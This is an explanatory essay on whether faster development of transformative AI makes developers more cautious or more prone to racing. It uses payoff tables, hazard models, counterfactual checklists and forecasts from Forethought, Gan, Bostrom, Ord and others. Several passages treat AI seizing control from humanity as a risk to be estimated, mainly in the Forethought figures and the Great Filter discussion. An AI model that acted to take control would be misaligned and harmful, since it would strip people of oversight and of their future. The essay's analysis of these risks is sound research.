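# Comparing development paths of transformative technologies: does faster arrival favour caution or racing?

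## What is being compared: paths, arrival dates and races

A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society lives and works, as farming and later factory machinery did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) grades possible AI systems by how deeply they would change society, and reserves the top grade for those whose effects would match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a technology can arrive sooner or later, be developed by one group or many, and come before or after the tools that would make it safe. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to work out which of these paths is least dangerous, and whether developers become more careful or start racing when the technology is close. Most of their work concerns advanced AI, with nuclear weapons as the main historical comparison.

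AI systems able to do all the research work of an AI laboratory might arrive in 5 years or in 20. These two paths would differ in many ways besides the date, and asking which is better means comparing all the differences at once. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, describes a similar pair, with full automation of AI research in 2027 or in 2045. In its 2027 scenario, the developer is very probably one of today's leading American companies, most governments and industries still make little use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. In its 2045 scenario, China is as likely as the United States to be in front, AI has long been part of the economy, and people who study AI safety have had about twenty more years to learn. These are judgements, and some may be wrong.

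The cause of a delay matters too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene. A ten-year delay that governments chose is different from one that happens because the research is hard, even if both end in 2040.

The comparison is between development paths. A development path is a sequence of who develops which technology, when, and with what precautions. The arrival date is only one part of it. For example, in one path, two American companies develop the technology in 2031, each using a tenth of its computing power for safety.

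### Arrival dates and the takeoff period

An arrival date is the date at which a technology first reaches a stated level of capability. The level must be stated because forecasters use different ones. Forethought's 2045 date is for the full automation of AI research, while the AI Futures Project's 2040 date is for superintelligence, a later milestone. Comparing the dates without these milestones would put the two events in the wrong order.

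The takeoff period is the time from AI that automates AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also treats the automation of research as the start of takeoff. It forecasts only the time until AI takes over coding or research, which forecasters call timelines, and does not cover the takeoff that follows. Estimates of the takeoff period vary widely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who use somewhat looser endpoints, call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days and slow if it lasts years or decades. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a scenario in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, with the first half of the climb in capability taking about 15 months and the second half about 3.

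### Racing, pacing and the payoff table

Racing means developing as fast as possible, at the expense of precautions, to arrive before rivals. A laboratory that works as fast as it can but has no competitors is not racing, and neither is one that cuts its testing because it has run out of money. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also define racing by its motive, so a country races when the aim of reaching AGI before others is the main driver of its AI policy.

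Pacing means developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. For example, a company might hold back a finished model for six months while its testers work. Several heads of AI companies called for pacing in this sense in September 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, racing, while safety advances at a fixed speed in between. A firm that starts level with safety and matches its speed runs no risk of disaster, but going faster opens a gap and creates a risk that lasts until the gap closes.

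How much a leading developer can slow down without being caught depends on its lead, meaning how many months or years it is ahead of the next developer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an estimate that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A leader whose rival moves more slowly can therefore delay for longer than its lead before the rival catches up.

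Developers who would all prefer to be careful may still race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which competition can push companies to spend less on safety than they would if they could count on one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a table of payoffs for two developers, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and the numbers show only how each developer ranks the outcomes.

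| | B is careful | B cuts corners and races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners and races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and B's position is the same, so both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If A became careful while B kept racing, A would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out an equilibrium of this sort for several teams, each free to skimp on precautions in order to finish first.

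The outcome depends on the four numbers, and people who study AI disagree about them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject the table. They think a race is more dangerous than its advocates allow and doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, so they lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 and that of racing alone from 4 to 3. A developer facing a careful rival then gains nothing by racing, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains one too, because racing against a racing rival still yields 1 rather than 0, and what each developer does depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a different model, in which racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of danger.

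A dilemma can also exist without showing in the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave players a choice each round between Safe and Unsafe, with 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. Judged by those points alone, players have no reason to want mutual caution. Mutual caution brings the higher expected total only when steady unsafe play carries more than about a 13 percent chance of losing everything. Whether a contest is a dilemma therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether the players take it into account.

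The table contains no dates, so a nearer arrival can change what developers do only by changing the payoffs or developers' beliefs about them. It might raise the reward for racing alone because the prize is closer, but it might equally lower the payoff of mutual racing because the disaster is closer too.

### Four meanings of "faster"

People call one path faster than another for at least four different reasons, and each bears differently on safety.

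An earlier start brings every stage of development forward without changing the stages themselves. If a ten-year programme begins in 2025 instead of 2035, each stage comes ten years sooner but lasts just as long. The world has ten fewer years to prepare before the programme begins.

A shorter takeoff leaves less time in the stage when AI is already speeding up its own development. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* has AI reach superhuman coding ability in 2032 on every branch, and varies only how fast development goes after that. A government that knew AI would reach this ability in 2032 would still not know whether it had weeks or years to respond.

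A path can also be faster in that fewer steps remain. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race as a series of development rounds. In each round, a team either pays for precautions or skips them and gains a larger share of the market by moving faster. A developer faces the temptation to skip precautions once in each remaining round, and the number of rounds need not be proportional to the time left. For example, a technology that needs three more discoveries, each taking five years, arrives in fifteen years, as does one that needs thirty more improvements, each taking six months. The developer with thirty steps left has many more chances to watch its rival and respond.

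Finally, the same developers can put in more effort. This brings arrival forward by less than one might expect. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, a laboratory puts a fixed share x of its computing power into research on stronger models. With Gan's scenario values, the length T of the period in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

At a research share of one half, T is 18 months. Cutting the share to a quarter raises T only to 22.1 months, because quadrupling the computing power spent on research merely doubles its pace, and because total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory has more of it by the later stages. Gan finds that three racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, and that a common rule limiting every developer's speed would stretch it to 69 months if set to suit the laboratories jointly. By the same formula, a 69-month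 period corresponds to a research share of about 0.06 percent, close to a halt. These are scenario values, not measurements, but they suggest that halving the research effort need not double the time.

A path can be faster in one of these senses and slower in another. Suppose that in Gan's model a laboratory begins the takeoff period a year late and then puts the usual half of its computing power into research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so its research starts at twice the pace. The advantage then narrows, because a laboratory that advances faster reaches each later level after fewer months of growth in its computing power. The takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 11, so the laboratory finishes about 5 months later than it would have without the delay. This path is slower by arrival date but faster in that it leaves less time to react during takeoff.

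Forethought expects the opposite pattern, in which later arrival goes with slower takeoff. If each improvement in AI is hard to find, takeoff starts later and takes longer. The two views are compatible because they concern different causes of delay. A laboratory that waits while its stock of chips grows will move quickly once it begins, but one delayed by hard problems will probably continue to move slowly.

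### Two questions about speed

One question about a faster path is whether developers become careless or more cautious when the finish is near. A separate question is whether it is better, all things considered, for the technology to come earlier. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted a similar gap in the debate on takeoff, where writers had argued more about which speed was likely than about which was desirable.

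Later arrival can make developers more careful and still raise the total risk of catastrophe, because other dangers build up during the wait. The danger that builds up with waiting is known as state risk, and the danger of the transition itself is known as step risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers on a 5-year path are careless and run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe when the technology arrives, while developers on a 20-year path are careful and run a 5 percent risk. Suppose too that the world faces a 1 percent risk of some other catastrophe in every year before arrival, and that the new technology would end that risk. The total risk is then about 14 percent on the short path and 22 percent on the long one, so the short path is safer even though its developers are careless. If the yearly risk is 0.2 percent instead, the totals are about 11 and 9 percent, and the longer path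 is safer, although the developers behave the same way in both cases.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Developers who think the technology is near might become very cautious, and an early arrival might still be worse because the world had no time to prepare. The value of the outcome also need not rise or fall steadily with the arrival date. Forethought estimates that, in futures where AI does not seize control, arrival in 2035 would lead to outcomes 30 to 50 percent better than arrival in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent better than arrival in 2045. It judges that early arrival concentrates power in too few hands and late arrival gives authoritarian states more influence. The percentages are uncertain, and a reader with different views about China could easily choose a different best date.

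The gap between Gan's 18 and 69 months is the difference between what rival laboratories do and what they would choose together. It does not show that 69 months is best for everybody, because the calculation leaves out customers who wait longer for better services and the losses that a catastrophe would inflict on people outside the industry.

The order of the steps in this comparison affects the answer. The first step is to state the counterfactual, the one thing that differs between the paths, because "AI arrives later" might mean a treaty, a shortage of chips or a run of failed experiments. The next is to add up the risks on each path. Those totals depend on an assumed level of precaution, so one then has to predict whether developers would keep to it, given their rivals and their leads. The fourth step is to check for overhang, unused inputs such as computing power that allow a sudden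 jump once development resumes, since it can cancel the benefit of a delay. The fifth is to check the order in which technologies arrive, because the same delay does more good if a protective technology arrives in the meantime. Only then can one weigh the harm of waiting, including the harm to people who will not live to see a late arrival. The last step is to test the predictions against cases in which developers believed that the finish was near.

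## Stating the counterfactual: what changes and what is held fixed

Whether an earlier arrival would be worse depends on what made it earlier. "AI arrives ten years sooner" is an incomplete counterfactual because it leaves out the cause. Cheaper chips, a bigger budget, an unexpected discovery or a stolen design could each bring the date forward by ten years, but each would change different things before AI arrived.

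*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists what cheaper chips would change besides the date AI arrives. Developers with more computing power can rely on brute force, so they need to understand less about what they are building. Small projects, which tend to be less careful about safety, get a better chance of success. More spare hardware is available when AI begins to improve itself, which leaves less time to respond. A theoretical discovery that brought AI on the same date might instead leave developers with a better understanding of their own systems.

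In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower global progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers if one imagines faster progress coming from rival companies spending more and the other imagines it coming from better science.

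### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability is due in year 20, and the safety work that would make it controllable takes 15 years. If nothing changes, the safety work finishes five years before the capability arrives. The table shows what happens under four changes.

| Change | Safety ready | Capability arrives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 15 | year 20 | 5 years |
| Everything starts 5 years sooner | year 10 | year 15 | 5 years |
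| Everything runs twice as fast | year 7.5 | year 10 | 2.5 years |
| Capability runs twice as fast, safety 1.2 times | year 12.5 | year 10 | 2.5 years short |
| Only capability runs twice as fast | year 15 | year 10 | 5 years short |

Capability arrives in year 10 in each of the last three rows. If both kinds of work speed up equally, their order stays the same and the margin between them shrinks, but if only capability work speeds up, safety is five years late. The arrival date alone therefore doesn't show which of the three paths the world is on.

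More generally, if capability work runs at a times its normal speed and safety work at b times, the margin in years is

20/a − 15/b

and safety finishes first as long as b is more than three-quarters of a. Safety work can therefore fall somewhat behind in speed without losing its place. When capability doubles its pace, safety work has to run at more than 1.5 times its own.

The example treats the two kinds of work as independent, but some safety work can't be done until the AI systems it studies exist. Suppose the last 3 of the 15 years of safety work require systems that first appear 4 years before the dangerous capability. Researchers then finish the first 12 years of work in year 12, wait until year 16 for the systems, and finish in year 19, one year before the dangerous capability arrives. A ten-year delay before the systems appear moves their arrival to year 26, the end of the safety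 work to year 29 and the dangerous capability to year 30, so the margin is still one year. A four-year delay after the systems appear would raise the margin to five years. The shorter delay helps more here because it gives researchers more time with the systems before the dangerous capability arrives.

### Whether growth in general changes the order

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that economic growth affects whether AI safety or capability comes first, even though a richer economy pays for more research of every kind. He compared imaginary Earths with economic growth of 1 and 4 percent a year, and thought the slower one had the better chance of achieving FAI ("friendly AI"), meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest.

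Yudkowsky's argument depends on the difference between serial and parallel work. Extra people can do little to shorten serial work, because each step needs the result of the one before, but they can do different parts of parallel work at the same time. He expected safety to need more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, while developers who did not care about safety could cobble a system together from many separate pieces. He also expected unsafe AI to gain more from raw computing power.

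Suppose, in the worked example, that 10 of the 15 years of safety work are serial, that all capability work is parallel, and that growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields (the fourth row of the table). Capability then takes 10 years instead of 20. Safety takes 10 years for the serial part and 2.5 for the rest, so it finishes in year 12.5, after capability. If growth were slower and each field had half its normal staff, capability would take 40 years and safety 20. In both cases, staffing changes by the same proportion in each field, but safety finishes first only with slower growth.

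Yudkowsky acknowledged that economic growth also funds safety research, but replied that it funds AI research in general, most of which he thought was pushing towards unsafe AI. He asked whether a conscientious person should take or avoid chances to help the economy grow. He did not propose slowing it on purpose, which he considered risky and unlikely to have much effect.

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) disputed the popular belief that faster progress must be good for the long run because progress has improved lives so far. He agreed that it improves the lives of people now and for the next few generations. But he thought that humanity itself creates nearly all the problems that could permanently damage it, so faster progress brings those problems forward almost as quickly as the means of solving them. In his view, if the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of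 1900, people would have had a better century, and then the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He thought the relative speed of different kinds of progress matters far more, an idea that underlies differential technological development.

The two men therefore agree that the order matters more than the date, but disagree about whether general growth changes the order. In the comments under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's conclusion needed a long list of claims to be true at once. He gave each claim at most an even chance and all of them together less than 1 percent, and added that even if all the claims were true, the harm from growth would be small. Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost any event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. Seven independent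 claims at one half each come to less than 1 percent, but claims about the same subject are seldom independent. Yudkowsky also conceded that the claim about serial work was the weakest part of his case, although he still put the odds in its favour at between two and four to one.

Other readers doubted that he had the direction right. One argued that the computer chip industry already had about as much money as it could use, whereas safety research had very little, so extra money might speed up safety more. In her reply, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace also concluded that he had the direction wrong. Another reader asked what would cause the slowdown. A cold war between the United States and China would reduce growth while increasing spending on military research, including AI. "Slower growth" is therefore as incomplete a counterfactual as "earlier arrival", and the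 serial-work argument applies only when the cause of slow growth reduces both kinds of research alike.

### Moving the whole trajectory

Even a change that kept the order of developments the same would affect how many years humanity lives through and how good those years are. Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, imagined a burst of activity that permanently puts science, wealth, institutions and morals one year ahead of where they would have been. Economists usually count this as a gain, because every later generation lives a little better. Ord pointed out that the result depends on whether the end of humanity also comes earlier.

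Suppose a future lasts ten years and quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. Advancing progress by a year removes the first year, worth 1. If the end has a fixed date, as it would with an asteroid, people gain a final year worth 11 and the total rises to 65. If the end also comes a year sooner, because progress itself leads to the fatal invention, nothing replaces the lost year and the total falls to 54. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

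Nobody knows which kind of end to expect, so one has to weigh the two. Let q be the value of a year now, Q the value of the extra year at the end, and p the probability that the end date is fixed. The expected gain from advancing progress by a year is

pQ − q

which is positive when p is greater than q/Q. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end is enough. Ord considers this a promising defence of progress, and he is careful to say that he has not shown progress to be bad.

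The probability of a fixed end is debatable. A reader of Christiano's essay gave most weight to outside threats, such as asteroids and contact with aliens, whose timing does not depend on human progress. Christiano estimated that together these pose a risk of less than 0.01 percent a year. The reader replied that even 0.01 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, or at most 1 percent over a thousand years. Over the next few decades, then, very little of the danger comes from outside, and bringing all kinds of progress forward would bring most of the danger forward too.

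The stakes are also smaller than they might seem. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a longer chapter by Ord, shows that the value of an advance does not grow with the length of humanity's future. The advance gives up a year at the beginning and gains either a year at the end or nothing, whereas preventing a catastrophe saves all the years that would have followed.

### Whether somebody else would do it anyway

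Some people think that deciding not to develop a technology changes nothing, because someone else will develop it. The technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*, gives this view some support. According to the conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research and development do not effectively stop. On this view, moving money away from a technology may delay it, but progress in other fields will eventually make it so easy to develop that even a tiny effort succeeds.

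Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continues. Human cloning may turn out to be an example of the second. Biologists have cloned other mammals since the 1990s, but most of them do not want to clone people. Although a few decades of reluctance cannot refute a claim about what happens eventually, they show that a technology can stay undeveloped for that long without inspections of every laboratory.

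"Eventually" can also mean after a very long time. Wheeled luggage appeared only in the 1970s, although both wheels and luggage are ancient. Paper lanterns rose on hot air before the year 200, but nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. An inventor who had built a passenger balloon in the year 1000 would have brought it forward by almost eight centuries, even if somebody was certain to build one eventually. The conjecture therefore does not show that restraint is pointless, which could be true only if somebody else would soon build what one developer held back.

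How long a company's withdrawal delays the technology depends on the other developers. Suppose that company A would finish in year 10, company B in year 12 and company C in year 20. If A alone withdraws, the technology arrives in year 12. If B alone withdraws, it still arrives in year 10. If both withdraw, it arrives in year 20, a delay of ten years, although their separate effects add up to only two. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would achieve little, even though a joint withdrawal would achieve a great deal. Whether "we would only be replaced" is a good argument therefore depends on whether the question is about one company or an agreement between companies.

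Replacing A with B also changes more than the date the technology arrives. If B is less careful, A's withdrawal may make the technology more dangerous even though it delays it. Bostrom, who did not treat the conjecture as a reason for indifference, wrote that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and institutions around them, and the choices people make, and that having a capability does not mean using it.

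### Defending an act by the reaction it may provoke

A developer can go further and argue that building a dangerous technology sooner makes the world safer. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, sets out one such argument, which Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* and credits to the engineer Eric Drexler. In this argument, technology X is very dangerous, and reducing the danger will take long, serious preparation. Society will begin to prepare only when it takes X seriously, which will happen only once a large effort to build X is under way. An effort that starts earlier takes longer, because it has less existing technology to build on. An early start therefore gives society more time to prepare, so people who fear X should begin building it immediately.

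The argument for starting early works with suitable numbers. Suppose that a project started now would take 20 years, that one started in year 10 would take 15, and that society begins to prepare five years after either project starts. The early project allows 15 years of preparation, from year 5 to year 20, and the late one only 10, from year 15 to year 25. But suppose accidents with weaker systems would alarm society into preparing in year 8 even if nobody had started the project. The late project then allows 17 years of preparation, two more than the early one.

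Bostrom uses the term "second-guessing" for choosing an action or message by the response one hopes to trigger. Its weakness is that the harm is fairly certain, while the benefit depends on a guess about how other people will react. The same reasoning would justify a company releasing an unsafe product in the hope that an accident would lead to regulation. Reactions belong in the counterfactual, but they have to include unwelcome ones, such as rivals speeding up, and the analysis has to allow for the chance that nobody reacts. Bostrom and Haggstrom also worry that if everybody speaks strategically, nobody can find out what anyone else really believes.

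Haggstrom thought that humanity would in most cases be better off with slower progress towards advanced AI, yet he had worked on two projects whose ultimate aim was advanced AI. He argued in his defence that what matters is how fast AI research moves relative to research on controlling AI, and that by joining the field he could raise the share of researchers who cared about control. He admitted that he might be deluding himself. His argument is still easier to check than Drexler's, because one can ask whether his colleagues changed their minds.

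### Learning that arrival is near

Learning that AI will arrive soon is different from making it arrive soon. Someone who learns that AI is five years away instead of fifteen also learns that the remaining problems are probably easier than they seemed, and that today's leading companies will probably still be in front when it arrives. But a government that shortens the wait from fifteen years to five by spending more does not make the problems any easier.

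Forethought's January 2026 note examines whether an effort to make AI go well would matter most if we learned that full automation of AI research will come by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is and does not assume that anyone has changed the date. An effort to prevent AI from seizing control is worth the reduction in that risk multiplied by the value of the future if AI does not seize control. An effort to improve that future is worth the improvement multiplied by the probability that AI does not seize control.

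Two contributors to the note, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of the future by guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. These are Mia's figures. Each row assumes that AI has not seized control and that the events in the rows above it have gone well.

| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding rule by a tiny group | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| avoiding other global catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
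| enough influence for people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| all four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

Will's totals are much lower, at 4.4, 6.8 and 4.3 percent, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to have influence. The proportions are similar, however, and 2035 is best in both sets. Forethought gives Mia's 2045 total as 14 percent, but her four figures multiply to nearly 16. Using the product reduces her advantage for 2035 over 2045 from about 93 percent to about 75 percent but doesn't change the ranking.

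On these figures, removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as removing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would exceed that ratio in 2027, because the risk is higher and fewer people would be working on it. It is less convinced about donors, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time and would have more to give later. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six. For work on improving the future, Forethought tentatively favours 2045, when it expects AI to be least likely to seize control.

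The contributors describe many of their numbers as guesses they cannot fully explain, and they say they might have ranked 2027 first on another day. Even exact figures would not measure the benefit of a delay. A treaty that moved arrival from 2027 to 2035 would give institutions eight more years to prepare, but it would not make the research harder, so it need not bring the slower takeoff that Forethought expects with later arrival. Estimating the treaty's effect would require reassessing the four rows and changing only what the treaty changes.

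### A checklist for stating a counterfactual

The physicist Herbert York did this when he wrote alternative histories of the hydrogen bomb. As an AI example, suppose company A is two years from a dangerous capability, its closest rival is four months behind, and A is considering a one-year halt. A complete statement of the counterfactual covers five points.

1. The cause of the change. A's directors stop the training of new models for a year. A court order or a shortage of chips could stop A for just as long, but might stop the rival too.
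2. Its size. If the rival carries on at the same speed, the capability arrives in month 28 instead of month 24, so a twelve-month halt delays arrival by four months.
3. What moves with it. The rival becomes the first to finish, and its precautions now matter more than A's. A's safety researchers have to wait longer for stronger models to study.
4. What stays the same. Chip production, the rival's budget and the state of the law do not change merely because A has stopped.
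5. Who reacts. The rival might hire A's engineers and finish sooner, or it might feel safe enough to test for longer. Legislators might treat the halt as a warning, or might not notice it. Each reaction needs its own probability, including the ones that A would prefer not to think about.

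## Adding up the risks on a fast and a slow path

To compare the safety of the two paths in a complete counterfactual, we need a single probability of catastrophe for each. We calculate it from the hazard, which is the rate of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year for 20 years. Multiplying gives 20 percent, which is slightly too high, because a catastrophe can happen in the tenth year only if the first nine passed without one.

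The solution is to add up the hazard over the whole period and convert the sum once. The sum is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. In the example, H is 0.2 and the probability is 18.1 percent. The two numbers are close when H is small, but H can grow past 1 and a probability cannot. Hazards are convenient because they add up where probabilities do not. Two independent dangers that each carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe carry a 75 percent chance together, while their cumulative hazards, 0.693 each, simply sum to 1.386.

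### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the distinction between state risk, which comes from waiting, and step risk, which comes from the transition itself. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to illustrate state risk. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

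A patient waiting for a heart operation faces both state risk and step risk. Every month without treatment brings some danger, which an earlier operation would avoid. The operation is also dangerous, and moving it from June to March does not by itself make it safer. The earlier date may make the operation more dangerous if the surgeon would have used those three months to practise. Speed therefore reduces state risk directly, but it changes step risk only if something else, such as the surgeon's skill, changes with the date.

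### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the world faces a yearly hazard s from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that the arrival of an advanced technology would end it. Arrival has a step hazard of its own, which would be k today and which safety research lowers at a rate of σ a year. If the technology arrives after T years, the cumulative hazard is

H(T) = sT + k·e^(−σT)

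The table uses s = 0.005, k = 0.2 and σ = 0.05. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Years until arrival | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.156 | 0.181 | 16.5% |
| 14 | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.169 | 15.6% |
| 30 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.195 | 17.7% |

The safest wait is about 14 years. Each extra year adds 0.005 of state hazard and removes about 5 percent of whatever step hazard is left. At the start, 5 percent of 0.2 is 0.01, twice what the year adds. By year 14 the step hazard has halved, so another year removes only as much as it adds. In general the best wait is

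T = ln(kσ/s) / σ

as long as kσ is greater than s. Otherwise immediate arrival is safest.

The total probability of catastrophe changes by only about two percentage points between 5 and 30 years, so the exact date matters less than the inputs. If s is 0.001 instead of 0.005, the best wait is about 46 years and the probability falls to 6.4 percent. If safety research achieves nothing (σ = 0), the step hazard stays at 0.2 whatever the date. Waiting then only adds state hazard, so earlier arrival is always safer. The probability is 20.1 percent after 5 years and 29.5 percent after 30.

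Faster learning justifies a longer wait only up to a point. With σ at 0.025, learning is too slow to justify any delay. Doubling σ from 0.05 to 0.1 leaves the best wait at 14 years, because researchers reach a lower level of danger in the same time. At 0.2, the best wait falls to about 10 years. With these values of s and k, the best wait never exceeds 15 years, whatever the rate of learning.

The right value of s also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that sees a 2 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a war might use s = 0.02, and would then want the technology immediately, although a 14-year wait is safer for humanity. So two parties can agree on how dangerous the technology is and how quickly it is getting safer, and still choose different dates.

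Natural dangers contribute almost nothing to s, since Ord's upper limit for them works out at 0.00001 a year. The rest of s is a matter of judgement. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers the state risk of the world before advanced AI low compared with the step risk of AI, which is a large part of why he thinks faster hardware progress is probably bad. In the same notes, Kenzi Amodei doubts that the state risk is comparatively low, because of the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations, so some step between a star's birth and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. The cause is probably not AI that seizes control, because such an AI would spread through space and be visible too. On this argument,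 s is higher than it looks, so waiting is more dangerous.

The argument only weakly supports any particular number. The hard step may be the origin of life, which is already behind us. One reader of the notes pointed out that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as a sign that the filter is in the past. An AI could also destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

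### How faster growth could make the world safer

The illustrative calculation brings forward one technology and holds the rest of the world fixed. Other researchers have studied what happens if all technology moves faster. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that the danger first rises with economic growth and then falls. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In the model, as summarised in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors choose between conventional and safety technology, and a larger economy runs a greater risk each year if nothing else changes. Faster growth can still be worth it, because people face fewer years of risk before they are rich enough to turn most of their effort to safety.

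Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument from simpler assumptions. They first assume that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which includes vaccines as well as weapons, and that the world passes through every level in order. Cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Moving through the same levels faster lowers this total because the world spends less time at each one.

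Suppose, with invented figures, that the world must pass through three 20-year stages before it is safe, with yearly hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent. The cumulative hazard is 0.10, which gives a 9.5 percent probability of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast and the yearly hazards stay the same, each stage lasts 10 years and the probability falls to 4.9 percent. People alive in the second decade would see the yearly hazard triple and might well blame the faster progress, even though it halves the cumulative hazard.

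Stopping progress would keep the hazard at its current level permanently. Even a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Going back to a safer time would help only briefly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard was perhaps much lower, and point out that humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

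So far the argument gives no reason to expect a safe stage at the end. If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning profitable but risky products or paying for systems that detect pandemics early. This sacrifice replaces the separate "safety goods" of the 2020 model, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains. If A is the level of technology, x the share of possible consumption that people keep, and c a constant, the yearly hazard is

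c × A^α × x^β

with β greater than both α and 1. Take α = 1 and β = 2, the values in their simulation. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if people go on consuming the same amount as before, x halves, and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. A society that gets richer can therefore buy safety without becoming poorer than it used to be.

As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy their wealth matters more. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this eventually leads even a government that cares little about distant generations to spend heavily on safety. The hazard rises, peaks and declines. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the hump-shaped curve that economists use to describe pollution in growing economies. Faster growth makes the decline come sooner. Expecting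 faster growth also makes the government more careful beforehand, because there is a better future to lose.

In the model, a catastrophe can be avoided in the long run only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's well-being than the previous doubling did. Otherwise, spending on safety never catches up, and faster growth may bring the catastrophe sooner.

In the simulation, year 0 stands for 1949. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the years from now until the peak contribute only about 0.03 to a remaining cumulative hazard of 0.43. More than 90 percent of the danger comes after the peak, over centuries in which the hazard declines at a rate that eventually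 slows to 0.4 percent a year. The hopeful result therefore depends on governments choosing well for a very long time.

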